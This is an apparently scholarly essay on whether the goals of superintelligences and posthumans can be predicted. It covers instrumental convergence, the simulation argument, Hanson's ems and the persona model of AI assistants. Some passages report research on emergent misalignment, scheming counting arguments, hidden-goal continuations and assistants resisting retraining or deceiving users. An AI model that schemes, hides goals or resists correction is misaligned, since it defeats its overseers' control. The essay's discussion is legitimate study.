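In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. We have no reason to expect her to prefer one world to another, and knowing how much she would like one doesn't help us predict how much she would like the others. He then asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

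If Sia has two options, nobody can predict her choice better than a coin toss, because she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever they are. With three or more options, Gallow finds some biases in her choices.

She leans towards options that leave less to chance. If an option is certain to produce one world, its value to her is the value of that world, which might be very good or very bad. If it could produce any of a hundred worlds, its value is an average of theirs, so it is rarely the best or worst option available. The bias is weak. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three options that leave different amounts to chance, her probabilities of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

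Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and that if she changes her desires now she is sure to choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her pick whichever of two worlds she prefers, while changing them leads to a third, in which she has *a* and different desires. If the values she assigns to the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.

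Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that rationality favours keeping one's goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because once it drops the goal, it no longer has it. They may be right that the agent makes no mistake, but a forecaster wants to know what Sia will do. While she still has her old desires, keeping them will usually help her satisfy them.

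Gallow's third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If her desires are random, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten. Her first move is easy to predict even though she is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. An option that leads to more choices later can also carry a greater risk of death. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is much more likely to play, because only roulette leads to further choices.

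This result depends heavily on the set-up, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face. The ten prizes show why that matters. If most of the plans open to a real machine began with obtaining electricity, a forecaster could expect it to obtain electricity without knowing the machine's goals. A theorem about random desires can't establish whether most plans do begin that way, because that depends on facts about the world.

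The random desires Gallow gives Sia are also strange. They cover every detail of how the world might go, so Sia is as likely to hate electricity as to want what electricity makes possible. In an online discussion, Gallow agreed that critics should target the way he spreads probability over desires, but he asked them, fairly, to propose a better way. The obvious answer is to use the goals that training produces, which nobody can discover by reasoning about all possible minds. Gallow himself concludes that people need to do more empirical work on this.

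### How much power is useful?

An agent might want resources without wanting very many. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity loses control permanently and catastrophically.

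Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world, and most people wouldn't enjoy controlling it. He thinks the usual arguments establish the first claim, and that people then assume the third without arguing for it.

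A defender of Bostrom can reply that the example relies on human scruples, which an arbitrary mind may lack. The pi machine, for example, gives no weight to fairness. So the dispute depends largely on whether the superintelligences people build will have one simple goal or many competing ones, including some that give weight to human beings. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, as Thorstad says, but safe to live with.

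Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more moderate conclusion. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of two options would give it more power. For example, it may be unclear whether a politician would gain more power from a fortune or a large following. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controlled practically everything would not have to choose between different kinds of power.

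These criticisms leave Bostrom with a conditional forecast. An agent with an open-ended goal, plenty of patience, easy ways to gain resources and no strong reason to hold back will probably try to gain them. Bostrom predicts this outcome but doesn't claim to predict the agent's particular actions.

### Limits that apply to any mind

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Michael Nielsen also gave examples of things that no mind, however clever, could do. He considered the common claim that anything the laws of physics permit will become possible after the Singularity. Even if this is true, he said, people would still have plenty to find out, because they don't know very well what the laws permit.

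One of his examples was Einstein's theory of special relativity, which implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this can happen and good reason to think it can't. If it can't, the speed of light limits a superintelligence too. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind spread across the galaxy could hardly think as a single mind about anything urgent.

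Nielsen's quantum example is more surprising. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, but nobody had noticed the limit before. People might similarly discover other limits on superintelligence from theories they already have.

He also drew on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Unlike an undecidable problem, this one can always be solved by an ordinary computer with enough time. In the worst cases, though, the time needed grows so fast with the length of the description that even modest examples would take too long to solve, and better programming can't change that.

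Limits like these hold for any goal and any kind of mind, so they are the most secure predictions anyone has offered about posthumans, though not the most useful. A superintelligence that couldn't solve the worst cases of Succinct Circuit Value might never need to. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics. Physics limits how fast a probe could travel, but a forecaster also has to know whether anyone would want to send one.

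### Would posthumans simulate their ancestors?

Bostrom's simulation argument depends on a question of this kind. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), he supposed that a posthuman civilisation could run detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors, and that the simulated people would be conscious. He then asked what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. The answer depends on three quantities:

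- *fP* is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
- *fI* is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running such simulations, or that contain individuals who are interested and can afford it.
- *NI* is the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Suppose each history, real or simulated, contains the same number of people. For every real history there are on average *fP* × *fI* × *NI* simulated ones. The simulated fraction is therefore

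fP·fI·NI / (fP·fI·NI + 1)

where the 1 stands for the real history. Say that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one in a thousand of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 is 100, and 100/101 is about 0.99. On these numbers, 99 per cent of people like us are simulated.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true, but not which one: almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running simulations of people like us, or almost all people like us live in simulations.

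The second possibility holds only if almost no posthuman civilisations run simulations of people. Many readers favour it because they think posthumans would have better things to do, but the example already assumes that 999 civilisations in every thousand run none. With the other numbers fixed, *fI* must fall to one in 100,000 before simulated people are only half of the total, and to about one in ten million before they are one per cent. Nearly all the individuals in each civilisation must also choose not to run simulations, or somebody must stop the ones who would.

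The computing power required won't do much to discourage posthumans from simulating human history. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

Anyone who claims that nearly all posthumans lack a particular interest needs to explain what would make them agree, such as a law that every civilisation enforces, or a moral truth that they all discover about creating people who suffer. Saying that posthumans are too strange for anyone to guess their interests is a poor defence of the claim, because if they differ greatly from one another, it becomes harder to believe that they all agree.

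The orthogonality thesis offers another way to avoid the conclusion. If posthuman goals were random draws from all possible goals, hardly any would involve human ancestors, and *fI* could easily be less than one in ten million. But posthumans would descend from humans or from machines humans built, and people are fascinated by their own history. A mind without that fascination might still find a few simulations useful, for example to study how civilisations develop. It is therefore hard to be confident that *fI* is high or low, and the 0.99 is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Anyone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can reject the argument at an earlier step.

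### The silence of the sky

Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, although the galaxy is old enough for many to have arisen. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox. Vinge suggested that alien civilisations may have gone through their own singularities and become so weird that we cannot interact with them.

Bostrom disagreed in 1998. He thought a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In 2012 he argued that once a civilisation can build a probe that travels to another star and copies itself there, it can colonise a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. This would take so few resources that even a slight reason to do it would be enough. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how to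 run it better.

A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about a million years. Stopping to build copies would slow the probes' spread, but the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. An expanding civilisation with a modest head start should therefore have reached us already.

Vinge's explanation has the same difficulty as the escape from the simulation argument. Suppose the galaxy has produced a thousand posthuman civilisations, and each independently had a one per cent chance of expanding in a way we could see. The probability that none of them did is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The explanation therefore requires nearly every civilisation to be strange in a way that also keeps it hidden from us. An incomprehensible civilisation could still be conspicuous, because if it used the energy of many stars it would have to get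 rid of a lot of waste heat, whatever it was thinking about.

The silence is much easier to explain if few or no such civilisations exist within reach, either because life is rare or because most civilisations die young. Bostrom's view of posthuman motives fits that explanation well. The silence doesn't confirm his view, though, because we can't learn what posthumans want from a galaxy that has none.

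The case for expansion also has gaps. The thousand civilisations might not be independent. If there were a good reason to stay at home, any sufficiently intelligent mind might discover it, and instrumental convergence would then produce silence. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the possible presence of other superintelligences would change the calculation. A newcomer might find that others had already claimed everything within reach, or it might stay at home to avoid attracting their attention.

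He adds in a footnote that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. Its reasons for acting would then depend on what sort of simulation it thought it was in. If it suspected that the simulation had limited computing power, it might avoid sending probes to every star in case this made the owner stop the program.

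## The view that human experience carries over

Some forecasters rely on posthumans resembling people, which predictions from physics or from instrumental reasons don't require. One argument for the resemblance comes from social science, and holds that what people have learned about competition and cooperation applies to other kinds of agents. Another is based on how the first posthumans would be made. An upload copies a human brain, and developers train language models on human writing.

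### Fog instead of a wall

Robin Hanson is the main defender of the argument from social science. In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon ahead, and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual." On this view, the future gets harder to foresee gradually, the further ahead we look. Hanson told the email list that September that it may be very hard to envision what our descendants will become after a billion years of improving their technology, but he objected to Vinge's suggestion that most of this change would happen within a few years.

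Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, therefore describes only the next era. An "em", short for emulation, is his term for an upload made by scanning a particular brain. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard results from economics and other sciences one at a time and combines the answers into a consistent scenario. When he needs further assumptions, he picks those that are most likely or simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

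Hanson predicts that ems would live in a few hot, dense cities, work perhaps twelve hours a day by their own clocks, and mostly meet in virtual offices. The economy would double every few weeks. Most ems would be temporary copies that end after a short task, and Hanson thinks they would see this less as death than as something they chose not to remember.

A scenario with this many details is almost certainly wrong somewhere. If ten independent predictions each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. But you can accept some of Hanson's predictions without the others, and a forecaster who got eight out of ten right would have done very well.

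### Why copying lowers wages

The prediction about wages shows how the method works. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three things:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete

Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer and power for one em cost $2 per working hour, that training a tax lawyer costs $500,000, and that each copy works 50,000 hours before it retires.

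1. If there is only one copy, its training costs $10 for each hour it works, so it has to earn $12 an hour.
2. If there are 1,000 copies, the same training is spread over 50 million hours and costs one cent an hour. Each copy now has to earn only $2.01.
3. If clients are paying $100 an hour, whoever runs the copies gains almost $98 an hour from each additional one, and so makes more of them. The new copies have to charge less to find work.
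4. A single owner might stop copying to keep the price up, so there has to be a second em lawyer whose owner gains by undercutting the first. That is the last term in the sum.
5. The wage keeps falling until it is not much above $2.01.

Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once people have scanned 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak an em. In this example, that means up to about $8. A human lawyer probably couldn't live on that, because they need food and a home.

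Ordinary growth models also predict lower wages when there are many more workers, but only under a condition. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies one to artificial general intelligence. Output is A × L^a × K^b, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital, and the wage is what one more unit of labour adds:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

If a is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour cuts the wage to a tenth, provided technology and capital stay the same. Better technology or more capital would raise the wage again. Hanson's argument holds even if they change, because somebody can profit by making another em as long as an em earns more than another would cost.

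The argument also assumes very little about human psychology. Most people might refuse to be copied for low wages, but employers only need to find a few who agree. Hanson accepts that governments could raise wages through minimum wage laws or limit copying through strong global regulation. He thinks such regulation would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

### Do economic models fit minds unlike ours?

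Hanson thinks economists can model AIs with no human ancestry in much the same way. Yudkowsky disputed this in a blog exchange in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that resembled humans except that they cost less and there were more of them. He wanted to consider what was inside them, because engineers could make a mind faster or bigger, or redesign it, and none of these changes is equivalent to adding more minds. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. Economists had experience only with humans, and Yudkowsky didn't trust their rules outside "the tiny human dot" in the space of possible minds.

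Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that people usually make the opposite complaint, that economic models don't describe real humans. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes, and have stable and selfish desires. To a first approximation, Hanson wrote, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human!" Economists could add to these models the ability to copy oneself, save backups, or trade parts of minds.

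Yudkowsky then conceded that, apart from their ability to enlarge and redesign themselves, AIs are more like economic agents than humans are. Hanson answered that economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and could treat a better mind part as a better product. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how easily AIs could improve themselves, which a model of product innovation takes as an input.

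They also disagreed about why agents cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that human economies depend on evolved feelings of honour and group loyalty, without which people would have to spend vastly more on policing one another. He thought AIs could manage without these feelings because they could watch all their investments at once and inspect their advisers' source code, and so would easily agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson replied that selfish creatures can cooperate through institutions with somewhat more policing. He argued that AIs would need those institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would put them at risk by robbing humans. He also questioned the assumption that AIs would be truly selfish.

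A reader of Hanson's post found the irony of Yudkowsky's complaint "huge", but still wanted extremely strong arguments before relying on inherited property rights for human survival. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares the humans who remain to retirees, whom workers rarely kill or steal from. I think this comparison fits ems much better than it fits other AIs. Workers have a reason to protect retirees' savings because they expect to retire themselves. Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible and retire after a few centuries of subjective time, so they would have the same reason. An AI that could keep renewing itself would not have that reason, though it might protect human property for another.

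### Which people, and for how long

Much of Hanson's scenario relies on human psychology as well as economics. He expects ems to fall in love, to swear at each other in hard-pressed teams, and to tell stories about conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), summarised the reasoning as saying that humans typically do X in situation Y, and ems are copies of humans, so ems will typically do X in Y too. But employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he wrote, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

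Hanson does allow for selection. He expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, and expects the people copied to be as elite as Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be married, religious and extraverted more often than other people, because he associates these traits with productivity. But 1,000 people out of eight billion is one in eight million, and such an extreme group may not share the traits of good workers in general.

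Caplan's objection is a good reason not to predict ems from the average person. But selection can't make a newly copied em unlike every human, because each one is a copy of somebody. A forecaster would do better to study the kind of people employers would choose.

Ems could become much less human by modifying themselves, but Hanson assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. He expects ems to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting long before they lose any major human capacity. He expects features to last longest if they support social life, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals. If he is right, we should trust predictions about how ems get on with their colleagues more than predictions about their taste in music.

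But Hanson also suggests that the em era might last only a year or two, and that a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed. That would give ems one or two thousand years of their own time to study their brains. They would probably learn something useful about how to reorganise them, so human experience might be a good guide to ems for only a few months of ordinary time.

In 2016 Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, AI not based on brain emulation would be less than halfway to human abilities. That now looks doubtful too, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while language models already write software and run simulated businesses. Hanson could still be right about what ems would be like, but they now seem less likely to be the first posthumans.

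### Characters learned from human writing

An upload would inherit its human traits directly, which is why Bostrom counted inheritance as a way to predict a superintelligence's motives. Hanson points out that you would have to convince a new upload that it was the emulation, because its last memory would be of being the human. A language model starts with no human memories, but it learns from an enormous amount of text by and about people.

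Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think this explains why AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude seem so human. They describe two stages of training:

- In **pre-training**, developers train a network to predict how documents continue. One example is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, the network has to model what each of them knows and wants. It learns in this way to simulate many characters, or "personas", including real people, fictional people and AIs.
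- In **post-training**, developers adjust the network so that it gives better answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues think that this mainly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

They credit earlier writers with the basic idea. To predict the effect of training a network to give a certain answer, they ask what sort of character would give that answer and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

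This helps to explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the network starts out 99 per cent sure that the Assistant is honest and 1 per cent sure that it is malicious. An honest programmer puts a security flaw in one program in a hundred, and a malicious one in every second program. If training works like ordinary updating on evidence, then after one flawed program the probability of malice is

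(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

and after two it is 0.96. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious. An honest programmer would also write insecure code if somebody asked for it, so the flaws were no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training is nothing but updating of this kind.

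They also cite evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. One study found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how much it is behaving like an assistant. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion in a network's internal activity as well before post-training as after it. This supports the claim that the network learns about emotion from human text, but it doesn't show that the network feels emotion.

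Some of the behaviour is hard to explain any other way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red ..." It seems unlikely that anyone trained Claude to say this.

### What the persona model allows

Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, though they don't recommend treating the network itself as a person. If Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, for example, we can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. They also compare training to praising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

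These predictions are about what the Assistant is trying to do, and the network may not be able to do it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some very unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They may be right, but this explanation makes their model harder to test. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the model and strange behaviour counts as a failure of execution, critics need to know in advance which failures would be evidence against it.

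The characters can also be nonhuman. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, and Claude continued with "making paperclips". This is a standard goal in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. Claude's answer apparently came from what people have written about AIs with secret goals. Knowing what people have written about AIs may therefore be more useful for predicting an assistant than knowing what people are like.

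Developers also select among characters, as Hanson's employers select among people. Marks and colleagues mention traits that Anthropic might want in Claude but that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or having no lasting memory. They suggest writing new stories about AIs with these traits and training models on those stories. If this works, the Assistant will become easier for its makers to predict and less like a human.

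### Shanahan's exotic minds

The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan uses much the same picture to make a more cautious point. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing what a chatbot does as role-play, so that people can use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" without ascribing to the language model human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan and his colleagues call these systems "exotic mind-like artefacts" and want a vocabulary that emphasises "their essential otherness".

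They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it, but a language model need not choose one at all. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. In their more detailed account, the model plays many possible characters at once, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

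Shanahan and Anthropic's researchers could still make many of the same predictions. A system playing a character who is afraid of being switched off might do what such a character would do, and its actions could be just as harmful as if the fear were real. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the role-play framing lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". But if only the role is human-like, human experience is no guide to what the system will do when the role breaks down. When researchers asked an assistant to repeat a single word many times, it eventually produced text that resembled its training documents, which nobody could have predicted from the personality of the character it was playing.

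### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They describe three possibilities, including the "operating system" and "shoggoth" views. On the first, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the second, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off in a situation unlike any in its training.

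On the "router" view, which lies between these, a simple mechanism chooses which character a network plays. Suppose the network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user is still deceived, but neither character lies, so a search for a dishonest character would fail.

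One experiment counts against the strictest operating system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant Claude would work on a probability puzzle, which it likes, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically gave each outcome about an even chance across many versions of the test. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

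### More training, and smarter characters

Training a system with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for results, could make it resemble human characters less. Networks that began with random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way without any human games, so their skill doesn't come from simulating a person.

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect the resemblance to last in assistants. A network that can already simulate characters with goals can easily use that ability to meet its developers' demands, and training probably favours reusing it over building a new one. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. One study found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another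 found that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when researchers trained them on hard chess puzzles.

Although developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, Marks and colleagues say they have not "intuitively found" that their model became a weaker guide, which is an impression rather than a measurement. They expect the resemblance to humans to be less secure if developers train AIs for work unlike anything a person does, such as reading industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories.

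This view is even harder to defend for a superintelligence. No superintelligence wrote any of the text that networks learn from, and Vinge's Law limits how well human authors can portray one. A network that learned only to imitate those authors would probably reproduce their idea of a superintelligence. To do better, it would have to learn from something else, such as the results of its own actions. Its aims might stay recognisably human while its methods did not, and people could then predict some of the outcomes it would bring about but few of its actions.

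An assistant's aims could also drift over several generations, because new networks learn partly from text about earlier AIs. Marks and colleagues suggest that this text might give future assistants a familiar character to build on. But each new character would then be based partly on earlier AIs and less on people, so an assistant could still behave like a character long after it stopped behaving much like a human.

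## Whether rejecting anthropocentrism supports presuming difference

Forecasts that start from human nature invite the complaint that they put humans at the centre of things. The critic often goes on to draw a conclusion of her own, by an argument like this:

1. Humans are not the standard for minds.
2. There are a great many possible minds.
3. Human minds are a small part of them.
4. So people should presume that a superhuman mind will be unlike theirs, until someone shows otherwise.

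Roden's unbounded posthumanism is only the view that nobody knows in advance of a limit on how different posthumans could be from us. The conclusion that we should expect them to be different is a stronger claim.

### The map and the dot

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In a 1984 paper, he wrote that there is clearly "not just one sort of mind", in a passage that Ball (2022) reprints in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted theorists of mind to take account of what scientists had learned about animals and computers. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in the space every mind that has lived on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, those that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that people could build.

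Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter on AI and global risk published in 2008, drew this space as a map. He put all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, inside a larger but still tiny circle for all biological life, and left the rest for other minds. His reason for making the human circle so small was biological. If a complex adaptation needed ten genes, and only half the population had each one, then one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has, which is why humans have so much of their mental machinery in common. AI designs needn't have anything in common, and he wrote that two of them "might be less similar to one another than you are to a petunia."

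Others have made larger claims about the space of possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and argues there are infinitely many. *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* infers that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because a human mind can run only a limited number of algorithms. It repeats a comparison of this discovery to the Copernican revolution.

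The first three premises are hard to deny, but the third is vague, because "unlike ours" doesn't mean much until someone says in what respect. Mind Matters (2022) quotes Sloman's view that the space of possible minds is "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", and has many extremes. A mind can therefore be close to ours in one respect and far from it in another. An octopus, for example, can learn to open a jar, as we can, but most of its neurons are in its arms.

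### Bug-eyed monsters

Yudkowsky gives good examples of anthropomorphism. In *The Matrix*, the artificial agent Smith stays cool and expressionless until he interrogates a human prisoner, when he shows his disgust with humanity through the same facial expression that humans everywhere use. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive, and assumed that the woman was attractive in herself and therefore to anyone.

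Yudkowsky also imagines the artist defending the picture by arguing that once the insect meets human women, it will notice that their skin is softer than a shell and re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want that change. The artist has kept his conclusion and found a new argument that contains the same mistake.

People make this kind of mistake even when they know better. In a 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people said that God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about him, they tended to describe him finishing one task before starting the next. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. They also imagined it as somewhat like a person, though less so than God.

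These examples show that people can't find out what an unfamiliar mind wants by asking what they would want in its place. They need other evidence, just as someone with a stuck thermometer has to estimate the temperature from the season and whether the heating is on. The insect probably prefers other insects because natural selection favours animals that mate with their own kind. This argument is based on how the insect came to exist, so it would be just as good if only two minds were possible.

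Yudkowsky says that the space of possible minds is too wide for anthropomorphic reasoning, but he doesn't recommend predicting an AI's behavior by counting possible minds. Engineers who want a bridge to carry 30 tons choose a design they understand rather than asking what an arbitrary structure would do. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences, he draws the modest conclusion that nobody should say that all minds do something or that none do. If there are two to the power of a trillion possible minds of up to a certain complexity, a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

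That is good advice for claims about every possible mind, but the first superintelligence will be a particular mind that somebody made in a particular way. In the same post, Yudkowsky compares the term "AI" to a word for everything except ducks. Most things that aren't ducks aren't alive, but if a friend looking at a duck pond says she has spotted something that isn't a duck, it is probably a goose or a moorhen. Knowing how a mind was made can similarly narrow down what it is likely to be like.

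### From a count to a probability

To get from "most possible minds are unlike ours" to "a superhuman mind will probably be unlike ours", someone has to decide how likely each possible mind is, which means choosing a probability measure over the space of possible minds. Giving every mind the same probability isn't neutral, because the answer then depends on how they divide up the possibilities.

Suppose only one of 1,000 possible final goals is recognisably human. Suppose also that there are four ways to make a superhuman mind: copying a brain, training a network on human writing, evolving a program in a simulation, and writing a program by hand. Assume for simplicity that the first two always produce the human goal and the other two never do.

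- If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a human goal is 1/1,000.
- If each method is equally likely, the chance is 2/4, or 1/2.

The minds and the forecaster's ignorance are the same in both lines. If there are infinitely many minds, as Yampolskiy argues, the forecaster can't even give each one the same probability. The probabilities must total one, but they would total more than one if each were above zero, and zero if each were zero.

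*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "at random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the procedure. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

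One reader thought this only moved the problem up a level, because there are many ways to spread probability over minds and almost none of them give much to minds that value human happiness. The essay's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because natural selection works on creatures that have to move around.

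Several things select from the space of minds in a similar way. Builders want products that people can use and will pay for. Training data made of human writing favours systems that can model humans. Shared tasks matter too, since anything that plans in a changing world needs some way to track changes. Some researchers also think that capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting minds to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a useful protein because hardly any possible proteins do anything useful. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing at random from all possible ones, and working designs tend to have other working designs nearby.

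None of this guarantees a human-like mind. Selection for usefulness could favour a system with no feelings, or one that pleases its customers for reasons of its own. To know which kind of system will result, a forecaster has to study the selection process, and she can infer very little about that from the size of the space of possible minds.

### The parody about addition

Counting arguments also appear in a narrower dispute about AI "schemers", systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, had suggested that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence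 for AI doom*. A network that has learned a real pattern must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has merely memorised its training examples can give any answers. By the same reasoning, there are more possible memorisers, so one should expect training to produce one.

Researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is about 430 million digits long. Of all the functions that get the 992 examples right, the share that also get even half of the other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate, yet the network learned to add.

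Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of questions. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and they were often very similar internally to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

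Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to outcomes when they have no reason to favour any of them. It works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each one equally often. If people applied it to the angles at which a die might come to rest, they would conclude that dice often balance on a corner.

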